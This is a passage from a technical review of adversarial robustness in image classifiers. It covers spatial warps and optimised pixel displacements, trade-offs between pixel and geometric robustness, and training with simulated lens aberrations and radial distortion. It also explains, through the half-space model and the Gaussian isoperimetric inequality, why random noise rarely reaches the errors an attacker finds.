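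Networks also learn incidental features of the warps they train on. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Engstrom and colleagues filled the edges left empty by the warps with either black or a mirror image of the picture. A network trained with black edges had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when tested with black edges and 40.6% with mirrored ones. Training on a mix of the two gave 57.0% with black edges and 52.6% with mirrored ones. Kireev and colleagues found a similarly narrow tuning to a single noise level.

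### Why gradients fail and voting helps

Gradient attacks work well on pixel values but poorly on shifts and rotations. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and the two shifts left accuracy at 62.7%, whereas taking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. The angles that cause errors form scattered groups, so an image can be classified correctly at 10 degrees, misclassified at 12 and classified correctly again at 15. An attacker can run a random search using only the network's outputs, without knowing its weights.

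Training is also limited because finding the true worst warp for each image would take hundreds of trials, and ten random draws are only a rough substitute. Engstrom and colleagues expect a better search to produce more robust networks.

Their other defence works at prediction time. The program makes several random versions of the input, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%, and returns the network's most common answer. This requires no retraining, but it works best on networks trained with warps. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, voting raised worst-case accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%. For the network trained with random warps, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 58.9% to 69.7%, about the same as with worst-of-ten training and no voting.

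Combining worst-of-ten training with voting gave the best results. The combination reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training used a slightly wider range of warps (up to 40 degrees), and the best combination on ImageNet reached 56.5%. These accuracies are measured rather than guaranteed, though related forms of voting can provide a proven guarantee against some warps.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml add a penalty when the network's output for a warped image differs from its output for the original. This extends tangent propagation to warps of ordinary size. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the worst-case error by about 20% in relative terms (a drop from 30% to 24%, for example, would be a 20% reduction). Even with randomly chosen warps, it roughly matched general adversarial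 training with a fraction of the computation.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a network can resist warps without losing accuracy on clean images. The proof assumes unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. It also assumes that all allowed versions of an image have the same label and that no two different images share an allowed version. Real training sets meet these conditions only approximately.

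### Warps optimised pixel by pixel

An attacker can also choose a separate displacement for every pixel. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, search for displacements that minimise

(lead of the best other class over the target class) + 0.05 × (unevenness of the displacements)

The first part of the loss compares the network's scores and stops affecting the search once the chosen wrong class is ahead. The second part adds up the differences in movement between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the warp smooth. On a 32 by 32 image, the attack adjusts 2,048 numbers, two for each pixel. Gradient search works well here, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' suggestion that it fails on rotations partly because they have so few settings to adjust.

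The attack made undefended networks give the chosen wrong label at least 98.8% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The changes were also hard to see. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds. The participants picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the attack on networks adversarially trained against PGD's pixel changes. The warped images succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, compared with 1% to 23% for two attacks on pixel values. The comparison is only indicative, because the pixel attacks had a fixed L-infinity limit, while the warp attack had only its smoothness penalty. The description of the test also suggests that the examples came from attacks on undefended networks, so a direct attack on the defended networks might have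 succeeded more often. When Xiao and colleagues directly attacked another defence, which slightly blurred images before classification, their success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Unlike the random elastic warps used in training, these optimised warps move pixels most around the edges of the main object. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise finds that such attacks tend to rearrange pixels in particular regions instead of changing the overall shape, no matter how heavily they penalise unevenness. Training on random elastic warps therefore gives little reason to expect robustness to optimised ones.

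### The conflict between resisting pixel changes and resisting rotations

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in a simple statistical model no classifier can resist both small pixel changes and small rotations or shifts. Each artificial image in the model belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1, and contains two kinds of evidence:

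- One strong feature has a mean equal to the class and a standard deviation of 1/α.
- A large number d of weak features each have a mean of α/√d times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

With α = 2 and d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only ±0.02, so it is almost useless on its own. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time, as often as the sign of the strong feature does.

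An attacker who can change each value by 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02. This reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum from 97.7% to 2.3%. The strong feature's accuracy falls only to about 97.3%, so a classifier can resist pixel changes by relying on that feature.

A shift or rotation disrupts the strong feature instead. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them has no effect, but moving the strong feature hides it among them. A classifier that relies on the strong feature's usual position then uses a weak feature, which is right only about 51% of the time. To resist shifts, the classifier has to ignore every position where the strong feature might be and rely on the weak features, which small pixel changes can reverse.

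Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average of the two worst-case error rates is at least ½ − O(1/√N), where N is the number of positions the strong feature can move to. For large N, no classifier does much better than always guessing the same class, which gives an average of ½. For shifts of up to 3 pixels, N is 49 and 1/√N is 0.14. The bound multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so it may be loose at that size. Real images are also much more complicated than the model, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

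They found a milder conflict in experiments on real images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 4/255 gave 71.0% accuracy under that attack but only about 9% under the worst shift or rotation. Training only against shifts and rotations gave about 83% under the worst of those and 0% under pixel changes. They then trained a network on whichever of the two attacks caused the higher loss for each image. It correctly classified 65.7% of images under both attacks, compared with the 71.0% that would be possible without a conflict. On MNIST, it classified 83.8% correctly under both attacks, compared with a possible 91.4%.

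The networks resisted each attack separately but were less resistant to a mixture of them. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

### Training on twenty-four transformations

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang extended this kind of test to 24 transformations in *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021): eight geometric ones, including elastic warps, six kinds of noise, five kinds of blur, two changes to brightness or contrast, and three simulated weather effects. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, drawing 50 random settings of each transformation per image and keeping the worst. Compared with training without augmentation, their method raised average accuracy across the 24 transformations from 21.4% to 50.0%, and accuracy on clean images from 68.4% to 71.8%.

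At each training step, Sehwag and colleagues apply one of the 24 transformations to each image, choosing the transformation and its settings at random. They call this robust training, but it is ordinary random augmentation with a wide mixture of transformations. They search for the worst-case transformation only in the test.

Sehwag and colleagues argue that a search during training is unnecessary, because worst-of-ten training took about six times as much computation for similar accuracy. This appears to contradict Engstrom and colleagues' result on ImageNet, but the experiments differ. Sehwag and colleagues used a smaller network and only ten ImageNet classes, and they tested on the worst of 50 random draws, which is a weaker test than Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 warps. Their baseline was also a network trained without random crops. Compared with such a network, Engstrom and colleagues'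 random training raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points (from 16.5% to 32.9%), not 1.5.

The mixture has to be wide because robustness to one transformation carries over mainly to similar ones. Training on a single transformation raised ImageNet accuracy on others in the same group by 6 to 20 points on average. Accuracy on transformations in other groups fell by 0.25 points on average. Training on all 24 transformations improved accuracy on geometric ones by 21.0 points, less than the average of 27.8 points from training on each one separately. For noise, the gains were almost equal (38.1 and 37.3 points).

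Training on these transformations did not protect the network against crafted pixel changes. On the ten-class subset, a ResNet-18 trained on all of them had 0% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 2/255. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training mixture raised accuracy under such attacks to 64% and reduced robustness to the other transformations by only 1 to 5 points.

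## Training with lens effects

Lens aberrations such as coma and astigmatism blur an image by spreading the light from each point of the scene over a small patch with its own shape and colours. Radial distortion moves points towards or away from the centre of the image, which bends straight lines but keeps them sharp. Training with simulated lens blur makes classifiers much more accurate on blurred images and somewhat more accurate under most other corruptions, but it does not clearly help against pixel changes crafted to cause misclassification. There is much less evidence on training with radial distortion.

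### From a lens fault to a blurred image

A perfect lens would focus light from a distant point onto one spot on the sensor, with light from every part of the lens opening arriving in step. In a real lens, some of the light arrives slightly early or late. This difference, called the wavefront error, varies across the opening. A lag of half a wavelength, about 0.0003 mm for yellow light, is enough to make light from one part of the opening cancel light from another, and the energy lands elsewhere on the sensor.

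*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* turns wavefront errors into blurred images in four steps:

1. Build the wavefront error W from standard shapes on a disc, the Zernike polynomials Zⱼ. The formula is W = λ Σⱼ AⱼZⱼ, where λ is the wavelength and Aⱼ is the amount of each shape. A bowl shape causes defocus, and a saddle shape causes astigmatism.
2. Compute the point spread function h, which is the patch of light that a single point produces:

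   h = |F{ P · exp(2πiW/λ) }|²

Here P is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside it, i is the square root of −1, and F is the Fourier transform.
3. Do this separately for red, green and blue light, and scale each patch so that its values add up to 1, which keeps the overall brightness unchanged after blurring.
4. Convolve each colour channel of the image with its patch, spreading each pixel's light in that pattern and adding up the results.

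Suppose a one-sided smear, as in coma, leaves 60% of a point's light in place and moves 30% one pixel and 10% two pixels to the right. A sharp edge with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 then becomes 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1. The smear differs between colours, so edges also get coloured fringes.

Tilt, one of the Zernike shapes, moves the point without spreading it. Radial distortion is in effect a tilt that varies across the image, so convolving the whole image with a single patch cannot reproduce it.

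The researchers used eight of the shapes to build a test, OpticsBench. It has four kinds of blur (astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and a category for defocus and spherical aberration), each at five levels of severity. They matched the size of each blur to the disc-shaped defocus blur in ImageNet-C, so that only the shape and colour would differ. The shape of the blur affected how 70 networks ranked by accuracy. Their order on disc-shaped blur was only weakly related to their order on lens blur, with an average rank correlation of about 0.28 (1 would mean the same order).

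### Training with random lens blur

The same paper introduces a training method, OpticsAugment, which alters each image as follows:

1. Pick one of the stored blur patches at random, with equal probability.
2. Convolve the image with it, colour by colour.
3. Draw a random mixing weight p. With the setting used in the experiments, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
4. Train on (1 − p) × original + p × blurred, with the original label.

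Because convolution is linear, the mixture is also a blur, with a sharp spike in the middle and a fainter version of the patch around it. At p = 0.3, for example, 70% of each point's light stays in place. Most training images therefore keep some of their fine detail, while the test images have the full blur, which is at the extreme end of the training range.

The researchers trained five networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes, using blur at the middle severity and no other augmentation. The table gives the results for ResNeXt50, a convolutional network similar to ResNet-50. The figures in all but the first and last rows are averages over the five severities.

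| Test images | Ordinary training | OpticsAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Lens blur and disc-shaped blur | 28.4% | 50.1% |
| Disc-shaped blur only | 28.5% | 45.2% |
| Lens blur with altered colours | 29.0% | 42.9% |
| 19 common corruptions | 37.8% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| Contrast | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.4% | 56.5% |
| Brightness | 60.9% | 58.0% |
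| Under L2 attack | 1.2% | 3.1% |

The gain was 21.7 points on blurred images. It was smaller but still large on the two kinds of blur that the network had not trained on, at 16.7 points for disc-shaped blur and 13.9 for the altered colours.

The average gain on the 19 common corruptions was 6.8 points. Five of them are forms of blur, and without those five the gain was 4.4 points. The paper names JPEG compression and contrast as problems that OpticsAugment does not fix, but its detailed results show small gains on both. The losses were on brightness and colour saturation, at nearly three points each.

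OpticsAugment raised ResNeXt50's accuracy on fog and contrast, the corruptions on which noise training often lowers accuracy, possibly because the mixing step keeps much of the fine detail and the network does not have to rely on coarse structure alone. The benefit varied between networks. ResNet101 gained only 3.6 points on the common corruptions and less than one point on Gaussian noise.

Accuracy on clean images rose by up to one point for three of the five networks and fell by about two points for ResNeXt50 and ResNet101.

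### Comparison with a stronger baseline

The 2023 experiments used no other augmentation, so some of the benefit may have come simply from more varied training images. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) extended the work to the full ImageNet, which allowed OpticsAugment to be compared with published networks.

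| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Clean images | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.1% | 33.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 40.8% |
| OpticsAugment | 74.2% | 41.7% |

OpticsAugment raised accuracy on lens blur by 8.5 points, far less than the 21.7 points it gained with ResNeXt50 on 100 classes. AugMix, which uses no lens blur, did almost as well and was 3.3 points more accurate on clean images. The comparison somewhat disadvantages OpticsAugment, because Müller and colleagues trained it for only 90 epochs with a simple recipe. When they trained both versions themselves on the 100 classes, OpticsAugment beat AugMix on lens blur by 11.6 points with ResNeXt50.

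Applying the two methods one after the other degraded the images so much that training failed. Combining them with random weights that limited the total alteration raised EfficientNet's accuracy on common corruptions by another 3.4 points, but somewhat reduced its accuracy on lens blur.

OpticsAugment also helped with object detection, in which a network locates and names the objects in an image. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when the network finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. OpticsAugment raised the mAP of a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, by an average of 7.7 points on images with lens blur.

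### No clear benefit under attack

The 2023 paper also tested four pairs of networks, one trained with OpticsAugment and one without in each pair, against the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The attacks on each network used 1,000 images and a stated L2 limit of 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary training | OpticsAugment |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| EfficientNet | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| MobileNet | 1.2% | 1.8% |
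| ResNeXt50 | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Three networks improved slightly and one got slightly worse. ResNeXt50's gain was 19 images, and its accuracy fell from 11.3% to 8.9% when only the cross-entropy version of the attack was used. The researchers conclude there is no clear trend.

The stated limit is hard to square with such low accuracies. An L2 distance of 4/255 is equivalent to changing one of the 150,528 values by four grey levels, which should hardly affect an ordinary network. The attack probably made larger changes than stated, or the distance was measured on a different scale. Comparing the two networks in each pair is still informative because both faced the same attack, but the absolute accuracies aren't informative.

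Robustness does not carry over reliably in the other direction either. An adversarially trained ResNet50 was among the least accurate ResNet50 models on OpticsBench.

### Blur from real lenses

Real lenses combine many aberrations, usually in smaller amounts than OpticsBench uses. Müller and colleagues traced light rays by computer through 718 published lens designs to obtain realistic blur. They picked 100 lenses spread evenly over the range of optical quality. The resulting test, LensCorruptions, samples each lens at five distances from its centre.

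Twelve pretrained classifiers averaged 81.0% accuracy on clean images, 67.8% with blur from the real lenses and 48.3% on OpticsBench. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points at the centre of the lens and by a further 7.4 points towards the edge, where aberrations are usually worse. The average mAP of eight object detectors fell from 47.0 to 38.6. Lens quality correlated strongly with accuracy (0.86).

None of the 12 classifiers was trained with OpticsAugment, so these results do not show whether the method helps with real lenses. It probably helps somewhat, given the gains on unfamiliar blur in the earlier experiments.

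Even the realistic test may overstate the problem for ordinary photographs. It treats each small image as a section cut from a much larger picture at full resolution. Programs usually shrink a whole photograph before classifying it, which also shrinks any blur. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, a patch 25 pixels wide in the shrunken 224-pixel version covers about 450 pixels of the original. Large blurs matter more for small, distant objects, such as a pedestrian who takes up only a few dozen pixels of a car camera's image.

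Lens faults can also be useful to a network. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a network to tell which of 16 regions of a photograph a small square came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, and did better when they exaggerated the lens's colour fringes. Blur can also help a network estimate distance, because it depends on how far away an object is. Training with random lens blur would make such cues less reliable, so a method that helps classification could harm these other tasks.

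### How radial distortion works

A simple model of radial distortion has one parameter, k:

r_u = r_d (1 + k r_d²)

Here r_d is a pixel's distance from the centre of the distorted image, and r_u is the distance from the centre of the source image at which the program reads that pixel's value. Both are in units of half the image width. Positive k gives barrel distortion, in which each pixel takes its value from further out, so the content moves inwards. Negative k gives pincushion distortion.

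A 224-pixel image has a half-width of 112 pixels. With k = 0.2, a point halfway to the edge has r_d = 0.5 and r_u = 0.525, so it is displaced by 0.025 × 112 = 2.8 pixels. At the edge, r_d is 1 and r_u is 1.2, so the displacement is 22.4 pixels. Doubling the distance from the centre multiplies the displacement by eight because the displacement grows with the cube of the distance.

At the edge, the program would have to read from outside the source image. It can start from a larger picture, crop the result, or fill the gap with black. The choice may matter, because networks trained on shifted and rotated images adapt to how the program fills the gaps.

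Fisheye lenses, which can have a 180-degree field of view, need a more flexible formula to describe their distortion. WoodScape, a dataset of driving images from fisheye cameras, uses a polynomial with four coefficients. Fisheye lenses also blur and darken the edges of an image, so bending rarely appears without these other effects in real fisheye images.

### Training on bent images

A controlled test would train the same network with and without simulated distortion, then measure its accuracy on both distorted and undistorted images. There is little evidence of this kind. *DarSwin*, the paper on networks for wide-angle lenses, trains on randomly warped photographs, but mainly to compare network designs. Jakab, Deegan and colleagues (2024) survey fisheye cameras for cars in *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*. They describe the literature on how lens faults affect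 computer vision as sparse, with harm found in some tasks and benefits in others. They also warn that more augmented data does not necessarily improve performance on fisheye images.

Distortion is likely to cause errors because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. In a fisheye image, a car near the edge has a different shape from a car in the middle.

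Results on real driving images are consistent with this. In *Exploiting the Distortion-Semantic Interaction in Fisheye Data*, Kokilepersaud, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2023) trained the object detector YOLOv5 on WoodScape. The detector's mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.496 for objects in the middle of the image and 0.433 for those nearer the edge. Objects near the edge were about the same size as the others and more numerous in training, so neither size nor scarcity explains the difference, though edge blur could explain part of it.

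They then tried to teach the network about distortion directly. Before training the detector, they trained its main part to group objects of the same class and, within each class, objects with a similar degree of distortion. They judged the degree of distortion only by whether an object was inside or outside a central box. Overall mAP rose from 0.453 to 0.464, with gains in the middle and at the edge. But the improvement depended on the size of the box. When they made it larger or smaller, mAP fell to 0.431 and 0.424, below the result without the extra training. The experiment used no simulated distortion and no undistorted test images, so it doesn't show how training on artificially distorted images would affect accuracy on either distorted or undistorted ones.

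In *Radial Distortion in Face Images*, Kabbani, Le Pessot and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect distorted portraits so that an online passport service could reject them. They distorted the training portraits with a one-parameter formula that divides by 1 + λr_d² instead of multiplying by 1 + kr_d², as the formula above does. The best detectors made almost no errors on images distorted with another formula, and they also worked well on 188 photographs from a phone app whose distortion method was unknown. Training on one simple kind of simulated distortion can therefore carry over to other kinds. However, the app let users adjust the distortion, so software may have distorted these images, not a wide-angle lens.

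Kabbani and colleagues also tested whether distortion harms face recognition. They distorted a standard set of face photographs by random amounts and ran ArcFace, a recognition system with no special training for distortion, on the results. Discarding the most distorted images hardly changed its error rate. They attribute this to the system's first step, which aligns and crops the face. The formula above is consistent with that explanation, since a crop that covers the inner half of a 224-pixel image with k = 0.2 has displacements of at most 2.8 pixels along its horizontal and vertical axes. A recogniser that crops first may therefore gain little from training on distorted faces, whereas a car's detector must handle objects at the edge of the frame.

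### Lens effects as attacks

Strong lens blur can cause errors even when no one searches for the most harmful distortion. The most severe astigmatism, applied to every image, cut ResNeXt50's accuracy from 77.4% to 10.3% when the network had ordinary training, and from 75.6% to 19.9% when it was trained with OpticsAugment. An attacker who could pick the most harmful blur for each image would cause at least as many errors. Blur this strong is obvious to a viewer, unlike most adversarial perturbations.

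A subtler attack would look for mild lens settings that still cause an error. Müller and colleagues' accuracy figures give only indirect evidence about this, because they come from fixed blurs, not a search for the worst one. Jakab and colleagues cite an attack that misled a ResNet50 by optimising vignetting, the darkening of a picture towards its edges. They also cite an experiment in which vignetting raised a car detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, from 83.1% to 89.0%. They caution that precision alone does not establish a benefit, since it does not count missed cars. Vignetting can evidently be harmless on average and still cause errors when an attacker controls it.

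For radial distortion, an attacker could try many values of k. Steps of 0.01 between −0.2 and 0.2 give 41 versions of each image, and neighbouring versions differ by about one pixel at the edge. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst shift or rotation in a similar way, and found that many images had some harmful setting even though most settings were harmless. Radial distortion might well behave the same way, although it barely changes the centre of the image and may therefore do less damage to centred objects.

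### Whether training can cover everything a lens does

A lens has few adjustable parameters, whereas a pixel attack on a 224 by 224 photograph can adjust 150,528 values. The idea that random training can cover everything a lens does is most plausible for radial distortion with a single parameter, k, because random draws soon fill its range. Testing 41 values of k per image also comes close to finding the true worst case, which is impossible for pixel attacks.

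Blur is harder to cover because eight Zernike shapes, each with five possible amounts, give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and far more if the three colours vary separately. OpticsAugment emphasises one shape at a time, so it leaves out nearly all these combinations. It can still help with them if networks respond similarly to similar blurs, and the gains on disc-shaped blur and altered colours suggest that they do to a considerable extent.

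Training on every kind of lens blur would still not prevent a network from losing accuracy on blurred images. ResNeXt50 averaged 55.7% accuracy on the four kinds of lens blur it was trained on, at the same severity as in training, which is about 20 points below its accuracy on clean images. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because blur removes detail that the network needs to tell similar classes apart.

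Training on random shifts and rotations can also give coverage that is good on average but poor for individual images. Similarly, a network that does well on randomly drawn lens settings may fail on the setting an attacker selects.

Training with lens effects also does little against pixel attacks. OpticsAugment has at most 40 blur patches, so it moves each image along at most 40 of its 150,528 independent directions, while an attacker who can change pixels freely can use almost all the others.

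## Why random noise rarely meets the errors an attacker finds

Random noise moves a network's output much less than a crafted change of the same length, because the effects of changing different pixels at random mostly cancel out. A network can therefore classify 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly and still misclassify an altered image more than 20 times closer to the original than those copies are.

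### A linear score in many dimensions

A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b from n pixel values and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. A change δ to the image moves the score by w · δ, which is the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If δ is limited to an L2 length of r, an attacker can move the score by r‖w‖ by pointing δ in the same direction as w or in the opposite direction.

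Random noise of length r points in a random direction. The squared cosines of its angles with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each is 1/n on average, and the typical cosine with w is about 1/√n. The noise thus moves the score by about r‖w‖/√n. An attacker's perturbation of the same length, pointed along w, moves the score about √n times as far, which is a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR image (n = 3,072) and 388 for a 224 by 224 color photograph.

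Suppose each of the 3,072 weights is either 1 or −1. An attacker who moves every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight changes the score by 30.7. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.55.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar result for linear regression on Gaussian data. As the number of dimensions grows, the performance lost in gaining robustness to random perturbations shrinks to zero, but the gap between clean and adversarial performance remains.

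### From an error rate to a distance

With Gaussian noise, the error rate of a linear classifier determines the distance to its nearest error. The part of the noise that points along w follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. If the clean image lies at a distance d from the boundary, the classifier gets a noisy copy wrong when this part exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t. Solving for d gives

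d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues call this the half-space model because the errors fill the far side of a flat boundary. In their example, a linear model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR image is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

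An attacker can cover a distance of 0.23 by making very small changes across the whole image. If all the weights have the same size, each pixel value has to move by only 0.0042, or about one grey level out of 255.

The formula also gives the error rate that a network would need in order to keep errors at a given distance:

| Error rate in noise | Nearest error, σ = 0.1 | Nearest error, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
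| 10% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| About 10⁻²³ | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Moving that error out to a distance of 1 at σ = 0.1 requires an error rate of about 10⁻²³. Nobody could confirm such a rate by sampling, since testing a billion noisy copies a second would find an error only about once every four million years.

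Training with random noise also rarely meets these errors. If a network misclassifies 0.1% of an image's noisy copies, the chance that it trains on one of these errors in 200 epochs is only 18%. An attack that follows the gradient can go straight to an error at a distance of 0.31. Even after Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% under the same noise.

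Stronger noise can push errors further away, because the distance to the nearest error grows in proportion to σ if the error rate stays the same. But the error rate is hard to hold constant, since strong noise hides detail that the network needs. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away, and a change of that size to an ImageNet photograph can be almost invisible.

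### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still predicts the distance to a network's nearest error. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested networks trained normally and networks trained with Gaussian noise. They also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

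Most results were close to the formula's prediction. Noise training mainly increased the σ a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, as its nearest error was further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

The search stopped at a distance of 1. The formula predicts larger distances whenever the tolerated σ exceeds 0.43, so the test could not check the formula for the images most resistant to noise. PGD can also miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance to it.

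A low error rate for one wrong class also does not rule out a much closer error in another. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. By the formula, the nearest "poodle" error should be at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, which the network classified as "indri", a kind of lemur.

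### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

A theorem about Gaussian noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and suppose that a noisy copy of some image has a probability μ, below one half, of being among them. The probability that a noisy copy lies within a distance ε of an error is then at least

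Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

This lower limit is exact when the errors fill a half-space. Any other set of errors with the same probability has at least as many noisy copies within ε of it. Setting the limit equal to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same as in the linear formula. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.4.

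The theorem concerns errors near noisy images, not near the clean one. A classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR image and wrong everywhere beyond that. At σ = 0.1, the length of the noise averages 5.54 and varies by only about 0.07, so the error rate on noisy copies would be 1%. The median noisy copy would be 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from one. Inferring that errors lie near the clean image therefore requires evidence that the boundary is roughly flat, such as the distances measured with PGD.

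Training with noise does not keep the loss uniformly low between a clean image and its noisy copies. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 added to every image, its loss was lowest slightly below that noise level and higher at weaker and stronger levels.

Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the theorem's limit. For each test image, they ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies and took the median distance to an error. The distances were close to the largest that the theorem allows, so errors could be much further from the noisy images only if the networks misclassified fewer of those images.

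Other theorems cover clean images, but they assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. Each class occupied a tiny share of the space, and the share shrank exponentially as resolution rose. With realistic values, one prominent theorem's lower limit on the proportion of vulnerable images fell below zero, so the theorem did not guarantee that any of these images were vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that this kind of geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

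Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier at higher resolution, measured by the mean squared change per pixel value. For a ResNet-50 with a denoising step, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell by a factor of four between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the L2 distance rose from about 0.9 to 2.9, and the network became harder to fool by that measure. In the half-space model, the mean squared change would fall even more if the boundary stayed at a fixed L2 distance.

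### Curved boundaries

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the √n argument to curved boundaries and to partly random attacks. In these attacks, the attacker receives a random set of m directions and may use any combination of them, so m = 1 is pure noise and m = n is an ordinary attack. They proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance to the nearest error within these directions is about √(n/m) times the distance to the nearest error overall.

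The proof measures the boundary's curvature by fitting balls against it from either side and taking the radius R of the smallest ball needed anywhere. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, R must be at least 5(n/m) times r. For pure noise and a CIFAR image, that is more than 15,000 times r, so with r = 0.23, R would exceed 3,500. The two most distant possible CIFAR images are only 55 apart. The proof for pure noise therefore covers only almost perfectly flat boundaries.

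The prediction held up well when Fawzi and colleagues tested it on four networks using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of n. The measured distances were on average 0% to 10% larger than predicted. The researchers judged flatness only from two-dimensional slices, which showed little curvature except where the regions of three classes met.

An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only ten times the smallest possible one, compared with 388 times for pure noise on a 224 by 224 photograph. In one demonstration, an attack limited to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various positions and sizes made a network misclassify a photograph as a pineapple, with a change that viewers could not see.

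More recent measurements show that a single flat boundary is too simple a model. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest error to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the next nearest errors in up to 50 directions, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The distance to an error grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent directions that lead to an error, so real boundaries must curve enough to be close to an image in many more.

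Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors form large connected regions near ordinary images. This contradicts the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the decision boundary. Noise can still rarely reach these regions, because the part of a typical noise vector that lies along 50 of the 3,072 directions has only about 13% of the vector's full length. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, particularly near them.

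*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats whether nearby errors exist and whether a given procedure can reach them as separate mathematical questions. Accuracy in random noise mostly measures whether one weak procedure, random sampling, reaches them.

### The MNIST exception

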